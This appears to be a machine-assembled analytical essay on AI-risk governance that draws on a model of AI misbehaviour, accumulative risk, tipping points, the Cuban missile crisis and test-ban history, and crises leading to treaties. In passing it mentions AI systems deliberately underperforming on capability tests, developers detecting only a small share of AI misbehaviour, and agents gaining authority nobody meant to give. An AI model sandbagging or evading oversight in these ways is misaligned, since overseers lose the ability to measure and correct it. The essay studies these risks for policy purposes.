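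In the coordination game, moving enough governments at once can restore an agreement permanently. But in the central case of EleutherAI's model, a lower starting share makes no lasting difference, because the share drifts back to the same level unless the effort to find and fix misbehaviour stays higher. If real AI development works like this, one thorough clean-up after a crisis would only delay the problem.

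### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that gradual pressure can also end in sudden disaster. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. The usual example is a superintelligence that pursues a harmless-sounding goal and seizes every resource it can reach. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

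Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices give criminals a way into critical systems, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe anything they are told resist attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Coordination fails in this scenario when it is most needed because the ability to coordinate had been eroding for years.

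Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread but not why recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. She also answers the objection that so many interacting causes are too complicated to track. She considers the complexity a strength because it directs attention to connections that simpler accounts leave out, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But she offers no measured threshold and describes finding early-warning signals as an open question.

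The example also can't show how much of the collapse is due to the earlier erosion. In her theory, a modest disturbance can topple a weakened society, but simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too.

Even so, the two kinds of risk need different responses. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear nonproliferation. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh wants both. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model of how humanity might survive powerful AI, arguing that the model would need to be more complicated to include accumulative risks. The distinction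 also implies that controlling the largest training runs is not enough to keep the coordination window open if other harms are destroying the trust on which that control depends.

### Why the warning may not come

In research on tipping points in climates and ecosystems, the best-known sign that a collapse is near is critical slowing down. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations last longer and often grow. The coordination game has a rough equivalent. As the cost approaches 1, a government that walks out over a minor dispute gains less by coming back, so it has less reason to hurry. Tracking how long members take to settle small quarrels might therefore reveal strain that a count of members would miss.

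Such signals can fail in several ways. Detecting a slower recovery takes a long record with many small disturbances, which a new AI agreement would not have. A large shock can cause a system to collapse while it is still some way from its tipping point, before its recovery slows. Conditions can also change faster than the system responds. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) describes two systems that both pass their threshold in year 50 as the world warms steadily. One changes state almost at once. The other does not finish changing until about year 100 and looks much the same for years, so an observer could think it safe long after it had passed the threshold.

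EleutherAI tested whether a rise in observed misbehaviour would warn of a bad outcome in its own model. When AI labour equalled human labour, 60% of runs ended well if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level, and 29% did if it was higher. When AI labour had grown to five times human labour, the gap widened to 79% and 22%. But for every run that ended well, another with almost the same record of observed misbehaviour ended badly, so although a rise is a reason to worry, the absence of one does not prove safety.

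A sudden failure may be easier to notice than a gradual one. In the run based on *AI 2027*, the jump in leakage caused a clear rise in observed misbehaviour. A comparison run reached the same end smoothly, with no obvious sign that anything had changed. To get this result, the modellers had to assume that developers could see only about 7% of misbehaviour. That is well below the range the modellers consider plausible, so the result shows only that such a case is possible.

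Some of the signs may appear in how people oversee AI agents. Bollinger and colleagues report that as agents prove useful, the people in charge check their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually give them authority that nobody meant to hand over. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings could reveal this drift, and outsiders can already read many of them. The researchers rate such records as only moderately informative, and nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed loss of control.

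### When an overshoot is recoverable

A collapse may not show at first after a system passes its threshold, and that delay can leave time to prevent it. Ritchie and colleagues show that a system can pass its threshold for a while and still return to its original state if conditions improve before it has changed too much. They modelled the Atlantic circulation, ocean currents that carry heat northwards, with an assumed threshold of 4°C of global warming. In one run, warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to come back down to 1.5°C, and the circulation collapsed. In another, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but came back down in 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened but then recovered because the overshoot was shorter.

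For a simple rise and fall in temperature, the system survives if

*χ* < 16 *τ*<sup>2</sup> / *t*<sup>2</sup>.

Here *t* is the time spent past the threshold and *τ* is the time the system normally takes to recover from a disturbance. The size of the overshoot, *χ*, is the peak excess over the threshold divided by the distance from the threshold down to the level where conditions finally settle. A system with a recovery time of 50 years could survive an overshoot of *χ* = 1 for up to 200 years. If the overshoot lasted 400 years, the largest safe peak would be a quarter as high. Slow systems such as ice caps can therefore survive centuries of overshoot, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon can survive only decades or even years.

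Institutions can have a similar delay, because governments need time to decide to leave an agreement and then to do it. Suppose the cost in the coordination game rises above 1 and each member then takes two years to leave, on average, at a constant rate. If the cost later falls to 0.3, the agreement recovers as long as more than 30% of members remain, so governments have about 29 months to bring the cost down. They have about a year if they can only get it down to 0.6, and about eleven weeks if they can only get it down to 0.9. Slow erosion before the emergency therefore leaves less time for a rescue, because it raises the lowest cost that governments can get back to.

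The comparison has limits. Ritchie and colleagues used very simple models, assumed they knew each threshold, and treated each system separately, although one collapse may set off another. For institutions, nobody knows the threshold or the recovery time. Unlike ice, governments also act on what they expect. If they expect an agreement to fail, they may leave early and cause the failure, or they may work together to save it.

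AI adds a danger that the climate models leave out, because an AI system trained while an agreement has lapsed will still exist after the members return. The delay before an institution collapses is the time it has to recover, but competitors may need much less time to train a dangerous system.

One outside commentator quoted in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) feared that readers would take the overshoot result as permission to delay climate action for a century. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the overshoot study, concluded instead that it is always worth trying to slow and reverse the change. His view applies to AI agreements too, since nobody will know when a threshold is crossed whether the loss is already permanent. But a rescue works only if it is quick, and governments that have not prepared are unlikely to manage one in eleven weeks.

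## Did the Cuban missile crisis reopen a window for arms control?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy sent warships to stop further deliveries and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Less than ten months later, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

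A former American intelligence official, writing for NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that the near miss over Cuba shook both sides and that they "lost no time" in restraining the arms race. His examples include the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1963 test ban, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969 and produced their first agreements in 1972. These all came after the crisis, but that doesn't show that the crisis caused any of them, and talks on a test ban had begun four years before it.

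### The talks before the crisis

Those talks grew out of alarm about fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts from nuclear explosions. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Protest spread around the world, but testing continued. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with 65 declassified American documents.

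In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Negotiations for a permanent ban opened on 31 October, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they talked.

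This moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. By the spring of 1960, the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend temporarily. Their leaders had only to settle the length of that suspension and the number of inspections, which they could have done at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the crisis closed the window for an agreement.

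Khrushchev ended the moratorium in September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history.

### A dispute over a few inspections

A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some tremors it couldn't identify. Khrushchev called the inspectors spies. He had some grounds for suspicion, since President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into a closed society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

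In the early 1960s, American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, which would cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, implying about 100 such tremors. If five of the 100 were illegal tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would have a 68% chance of catching at least one test. The chance would fall to 42% with ten inspections and 14% with three, the usual Soviet offer. Good intelligence would improve all these odds.

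The number of tremors mattered as much as the number of inspections. Ten inspections among 50 tremors would do about as well as 20 among 100. In late 1958, American Air Force analysts greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators challenged the new figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that the mistake wasn't found for several years. As a result, for part of the negotiations, American officials thought they needed more inspections than they did.

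In late 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections. Khrushchev restored it on 19 December 1962, less than two months after the missile crisis, and offered two or three a year. He believed that the American ambassador Arthur Dean had told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four would be enough. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), Kennedy wrote that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already a large cut from the earlier American demand of 12 to 20.

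More talks in January 1963 failed. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, writes that the United States eventually agreed to settle for seven inspections a year, while Burr and Montford report that Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to accept five, so the two sides were only a few inspections apart. Burr and Montford doubt that closing this gap would have produced a treaty, because other problems remained, such as Kennedy and Khrushchev's disagreement over whether inspectors could visit areas that rarely had earthquakes. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

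That spring, Khrushchev, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed by letter to hold high-level talks in Moscow. On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for easing Cold War tensions and announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not either. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 20 June, the two governments agreed on the hotline. On 2 July, Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Negotiators settled the text within the month, and the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

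### A treaty already on the table

The limited treaty was not a new idea in 1963. Each side had offered some version of it before the crisis.

| Date | Proposal | Underground tests | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | Eisenhower proposes banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 km | Left to later talks | Soviet Union refuses |
| September 1961 | Kennedy and Macmillan propose banning atmospheric tests | Permitted | Soviet Union refuses |
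| November 1961 | Soviet Union proposes banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Suspended indefinitely | United States and Britain refuse |
| August 1962 | United States and Britain propose banning tests in the same three environments | Permitted | Soviet Union refuses |
| September 1962 | Khrushchev proposes the three-environment ban | Suspended for five years | Kennedy objects to the suspension |
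| July 1963 | Khrushchev proposes the three-environment ban | Permitted | United States and Britain accept |

Khrushchev made the September offer in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a letter dated the 28th. He wrote that the Soviet Union could not accept a ban on the other tests if the United States meant to keep testing underground. Kennedy replied on 8 October, about a week before he learned of the missiles, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He rejected the five-year suspension but thought the two governments were "within striking distance" of a three-environment treaty, which he hoped to finish by 1 January 1963.

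The crisis therefore can't explain where the treaty came from. At most it explains why Khrushchev dropped his condition about underground tests nine months later. It may even have delayed the treaty, since Burr and Montford note that it prevented new initiatives in the autumn of 1962. On the other hand, Soviet ships were carrying the missiles to Cuba when Khrushchev wrote his September letter. His offer may have been sincere, or it may have been meant to keep Washington calm until the missiles were in place, in which case a treaty was further off than Kennedy believed.

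Having a draft ready did matter, because when the leaders became willing to accept less than a full ban, their negotiators had a proposal that both governments had studied for years.

### What the leaders said they had learned

Both leaders connected the crisis with arms control almost at once. On 28 October 1962, the day he agreed to remove the missiles, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to keep exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons and on disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that "as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress", and named the spread of nuclear weapons and a test ban as priorities. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian prints both passages. In a December letter, Khrushchev argued that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests.

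Such letters are weak evidence of what their writers had learned, because each man was trying to influence the other. Khrushchev had already written warmly about ending tests in a September letter, before the crisis. His change of policy on inspections is better evidence, since he offered something he had refused for about a year and risked criticism at home. But he made that concession to secure a comprehensive ban, which it failed to do.

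Glenn Seaborg's *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* describes trust growing gradually between Kennedy and Khrushchev after they ended the crisis peacefully. Seaborg chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American nuclear weapons, and he drew on his own records and those of Averell Harriman, who led the American negotiators in Moscow. Insiders may give too much weight to personal relationships, but they also see things that official statements leave out. Any trust had clear limits, since Khrushchev was still accusing Western scientists of trying to send spies in March 1963.

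The hotline has the clearest link to the crisis. Urgent messages had taken hours to arrive, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Kennedy proposed a direct line immediately afterwards. People had suggested one before, but the crisis showed both governments why they needed it. The original teleprinter link cost them almost nothing and required no inspections. Kennedy also drew a broader lesson in the American University speech, arguing that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an opponent to choose between humiliation and nuclear war.

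In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it recognises conflicts among its goals and changes its priorities. He found that the two governments had learned to different degrees in each of five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, control of them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. By his distinction, installing a hotline looks like simple learning. Kennedy's conclusion about humiliating an opponent comes closer to complex learning, because it made the rival's safety part of his own.

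Some Soviet officials drew a less peaceful conclusion. Kuznetsov is widely reported to have told an American negotiator soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States in 1962, so a Soviet official could reasonably have concluded from the crisis that his country should negotiate more while also building more weapons.

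### Other reasons for a treaty

Concern about fallout explains the content of the treaty better than the crisis does. The treaty banned tests in the places where they spread the most fallout and alarmed the public, but it didn't limit missiles, which were what the crisis was about. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* traces the idea of a test ban to a "standstill agreement" that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed in 1954 and that gained support from countries without nuclear weapons. Even so, the article credits the crisis with making the treaty possible. Public pressure had been strong for years and hadn't stopped either side from testing in 1961 and 1962, so it can't by itself explain why they agreed in July 1963.

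The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits that date better. China was developing its own bomb and opposed the test ban. Khrushchev turned to the limited treaty just before talks in Moscow at which the Chinese delegate, Deng Xiaoping, attacked many Soviet policies. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate. A CIA briefing at the end of July listed Soviet motives as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, opposing China, and easing tension in Europe so that the Soviet Union could spend less on defence. Burr and Montford's summary of the briefing does not mention lingering fear from the crisis, although that fear may have contributed to the wish for calm in Europe.

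But the crisis had worsened the Soviet quarrel with China. Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of retreating over Cuba. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Hits Communist China* (1962) reports that he answered in December by calling the settlement "a triumph of sanity" and condemning "dogmatists" who would risk nuclear war. A test ban let him defend the same policy. The crisis may have affected the treaty partly by deepening the split with China, so the two can't be treated as completely separate causes.

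The calm over Berlin in 1963 may have been another effect of the crisis. Costlow (2025), in *Deterring Opportunistic Aggression During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, shows that the danger there was still acute in October 1962. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister warned Kennedy that his government would be "compelled" to end the Western presence in the city if the two sides could not agree. Many American officials thought the missiles were meant to give Khrushchev leverage over Berlin. If they were right, pressure on the city eased partly because he lost that leverage.

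Both countries also had military reasons to accept a limited ban. They had just finished large series of tests and could continue testing underground. In July 1962, months before the crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that even a comprehensive ban would probably benefit the United States, which was ahead in weapon design. Satellite reconnaissance mattered much less for the test ban than for SALT, since instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect atmospheric explosions. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost at once. For SALT, satellites allowed each side to count the other's missile launchers without sending inspectors.

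The hotline would probably not have come so soon without the crisis. A limited test ban might well have come anyway, perhaps a year or two earlier or later. The crisis seems to have made both leaders more willing to accept a partial agreement, and it increased Chinese pressure on Khrushchev. The later agreements are harder to attribute to the crisis. China tested its first bomb in 1964, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union a new reason to want the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The SALT agreements came ten years after the crisis and eight years after Khrushchev left office.

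### What the treaty left untouched

Under the limited ban, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground, where they continued routinely for decades. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy had to promise a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, one of four safeguards they asked for. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* quotes Seaborg's judgement that this was "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The United States also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing until 1993.

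The treaty protected public health because the two superpowers stopped their atmospheric tests. But France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France into the 1970s and China until 1980. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it had still not come into force by 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, published that year.

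Meanwhile, both arsenals grew. The United States had about 25,500 warheads in 1962 and a peak of just over 31,000 in 1967, according to declassified government figures. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 3,300 in 1962, more than 14,000 in 1972 and around 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The Soviet stockpile therefore more than quadrupled in the decade when, according to NTI, both countries were determined to constrain the arms race.

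The SALT agreements of 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both sides kept adding warheads. The Soviet build-up may have helped make SALT possible, because the Soviet Union had less reason to fear a freeze once it had roughly caught up. If the humiliation of 1962 encouraged that build-up, the crisis may have contributed to SALT, but only after the Soviet arsenal had grown much larger.

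### Managing a rivalry or preventing one

The best chance to prevent a nuclear arms race came in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and it ended when governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. The Cuban missile crisis did not restore that chance. By 1962 there were tens of thousands of warheads, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to give up its own. Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963) points out that neither government even tried to negotiate a disarmament treaty after the crisis.

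A comprehensive test ban was a smaller opportunity that remained open for longer. It would have left existing weapons alone but made new ones much harder to develop. Governments came close to agreeing on a ban in 1960, and the crisis briefly revived the talks, but they failed again over inspections. The crisis made the leaders want an agreement more, but underground tests were still hard to tell from earthquakes, and Khrushchev still would not accept more than three inspections a year.

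After the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to manage a rivalry that both expected to continue. They could communicate faster in an emergency, stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and eventually set some limits on missiles. These measures made the competition less dangerous without ending it, which mattered because a misunderstanding could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

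The two powers still hoped to prevent other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when only four had tested them so far. A month earlier, his disarmament agency had concluded that a test ban by itself would not do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but would improve the chances of other measures against it. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares historical crises with possible AI disasters, makes a similar argument in hindsight, describing the hotline and the test ban as "scaffolding" for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT. By 2013 the number of nuclear-armed countries had roughly doubled since the treaty, but it was still far lower than Kennedy had feared. Security guarantees and the cost of the weapons also held it down.

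Preventive agreements do not always need a crisis. In December 1959, nearly three years before the Cuban missile crisis, twelve countries including the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets its members inspect one another's stations. The Soviet Union accepted unlimited inspections there while insisting on a low limit for inspections at home, presumably because it had no weapons in Antarctica to hide. Prevention was easier in Antarctica because no government yet had much to give up there.

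### How closely AI resembles the case

Kennedy and Khrushchev could each order tests to stop, and they could settle a crisis by exchanging letters. A later official memorandum published by the Office of the Historian called their agreement over Cuba an implicit understanding, "never formally buttoned down". The situation with AI is partly similar, since the United States and China host most of the leading developers. But private companies build the technology, so a president who wanted to restrain it would have to deal with them as well as a rival government. The Option Space predicts that domestic competition, political polarisation and the growing treatment of AI as a security matter will make early agreement harder than it was for Antarctica.

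Kennedy and Khrushchev had less freedom in 1963 than this comparison suggests. Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs and two-thirds of the Senate, and according to Brac, factions opposed to compromise restrained both men. The treaty worked without France and China because their tests did not stop the superpowers from complying. A limit on AI training would be more vulnerable to countries that stayed outside it if one of them could build a dangerous model and release it to everyone.

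The nuclear agreements that succeeded covered things a rival could observe from a distance. Instruments far away can detect an atmospheric explosion, and a missile silo shows up in a photograph. Large data centres are visible too, but a photograph doesn't show what their chips are computing or how many copies of a model file exist. The MIRI draft, which would limit training and place inspectors in data centres, resembles the comprehensive test ban more than the limited one, because it aims to stop the next generation of the technology and depends on access inside a rival's territory. The Cuban case therefore gives more reason to expect a crisis to produce an emergency hotline, or a ban on some visible and unpopular activity, than a halt to AI development.

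The leaders of 1962 had also felt the danger themselves, having spent days making decisions that might have started a nuclear war. The Option Space observes that the extreme risks of AI can still strike policymakers as remote or like science fiction. It notes that evidence of AI systems deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities led to no international action. An AI disaster could make the danger as vivid as it was in 1962, but leaders might disagree about what had caused it, whereas Moscow and Washington both knew whose missiles were in Cuba.

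The nuclear agreements also built on one another slowly, and the first limits on missiles came ten years after the crisis. Warheads did not become easier for private individuals to build during that time. If the compute needed to train a given AI model fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years.

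## When do crises lead to international agreements?

The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow within eight months. Other crises have produced treaties sooner or not at all. Much of what political scientists know about why the outcomes differ comes from studying how disasters change policy within a single country.

The standard account is in John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which describes three separate streams in politics. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work on solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the national mood. A policy window opens when the three streams meet. According to Brookings'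 *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built on a 1972 theory in which problems, solutions and decision makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

Attention often jumps to a new problem before anyone can work out a solution to the old one, so Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that solutions may have to exist in advance. They write that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

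Kingdon was explaining American policy, but a treaty needs a window to be open in several countries at once. If the United States and China each had favourable politics one year in five, and the two were unrelated, their good years would coincide one year in 25 on average. A crisis that alarms both governments makes this overlap more likely. Treaties might therefore depend on crises even more than domestic laws do.

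### Focusing events and fading attention

Kingdon called a disaster that pushes a problem onto the agenda a "focusing event", and the political scientist Thomas Birkland made the term precise enough to measure. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change the agenda.

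Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, but that interest groups then compete to widen the issue or contain it. After an AI disaster, companies might blame a careless customer while campaigners blamed the technology. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later criticised his early models for examining the event but not whether solutions and politics were ready for it.

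Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which people become alarmed at a newly discovered problem, then become less interested as they realise what solving it would cost. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the time for policy change lasts roughly as long as the public and the media focus on the disaster and the recovery, so its length varies. The Oil Pollution Act, which ended a long deadlock in Congress, became law 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989.

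Attention is not always proportional to harm either. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. About 700 extra cases of SARS in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more newspaper stories, and about eight extra human cases of avian flu with roughly a third more entries in the Record. COVID-19 dominated both, and Congress passed eleven laws on it between March and August 2020. All eleven dealt with the immediate effects rather than with preventing another pandemic. The study appeared early in the pandemic, when it was too soon to expect much prevention, but it shows that a crisis can absorb a government's attention without leading it to address the next one.

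### Seven crises and what followed

| Crisis | International result | New binding duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982 | No |
| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Yes, after 28 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | Yes, after five months |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Revised International Health Regulations, May 2005 | Yes, about two years after the outbreak ended |
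| Fukushima, March 2011 | Action plan, September 2011 | No |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 | New emergencies programme at the World Health Organization (WHO), 2016 | No |
| COVID-19, from December 2019 | Amended health regulations, 2024; Pandemic Agreement, adopted May 2025 | The amendments only, so far |

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted but released very little radiation. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded a body to inspect its own plants. No other country had suffered, so none pressed for a treaty. In 1984 and 1985, however, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents that cross borders.

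Chernobyl made those guidelines urgent. The Soviet Union announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, diplomats had turned the guidelines into two binding conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors, so even the fastest success on the list was closer to the Moscow hotline than to an agreement that limits what states may do. States did not agree on a binding safety treaty until 1994, and they enforce it mainly by reviewing one another's reports.

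The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits, and the industry could expect to sell substitutes. An AI company has no obvious substitute to sell if governments forbid it to train stronger models.

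When SARS broke out, WHO had already been revising its health regulations since 1995. Ebola showed how slowly WHO declared emergencies, but it led to a reorganisation rather than a treaty. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed binding new safety standards for reactors. The United States and other governments rejected them, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

COVID-19 killed far more people than the other six events together, yet the treaty it prompted is still unfinished. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one, and according to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments made from them. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that the annex would give WHO rapid access to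 20% of participating manufacturers' output in a pandemic, and that developing countries, the United States and rich European countries disagree over it.

In September 2026, negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that several delegations saw no reason to rush. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the target for finishing the annex is now May 2027, more than seven years after the first COVID-19 cases.

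### Five conditions

The newsletter quoted earlier, which compares historical crises with possible AI disasters, proposes five conditions that help a crisis produce an agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, a ready solution and aligned politics. The table applies them to the same seven crises. The ratings are rough, and a reasonable reader could reverse some of them.

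| Crisis | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Ready solution | Aligned politics | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | No | No |
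| Ebola | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

All seven cases had an institution, either the IAEA, WHO or the UN Environment Programme, so we can't tell from them whether having one makes a difference. It plausibly does, since the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and finding a forum that both Cold War blocs trusted would have taken time. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, is a partial test. It led to very little international governance, which *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the lack of any body with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

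A clear cause seems to matter less than the list implies. The causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were known, but neither accident led to a treaty. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still flying instruments over Antarctica to find out whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Governments relied on the older, broader theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Uncertainty seems to hinder agreement more when it is about who is to blame. Nobody accused a rival government of causing the ozone hole, whereas Washington and Beijing quarrelled over the origin of COVID-19.

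Cross-border harm separates Chernobyl from the other two nuclear accidents, but Ebola and COVID-19 crossed borders too. Political alignment fits the results best, though partly because people tend to judge alignment by whether governments agreed. To use alignment in forecasting, analysts would have to rate it before they knew the result.

Whether a solution was ready before the crisis is easier to check, because drafts are dated. Negotiators had already been working for years when Chernobyl exploded, the ozone hole was discovered and SARS broke out. The 1963 test ban treaty fits the same pattern. Work on the pandemic agreement, by contrast, started almost from nothing two years into the emergency. This is the most useful finding for anyone preparing for an AI crisis, because people can write a draft without waiting for politics to change.

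Seven cases can't settle much, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and seven cases cover at most seven of them. The cases were also chosen because they are famous, which favours crises that led to something. They leave out agreements reached without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty, and forgotten near misses.

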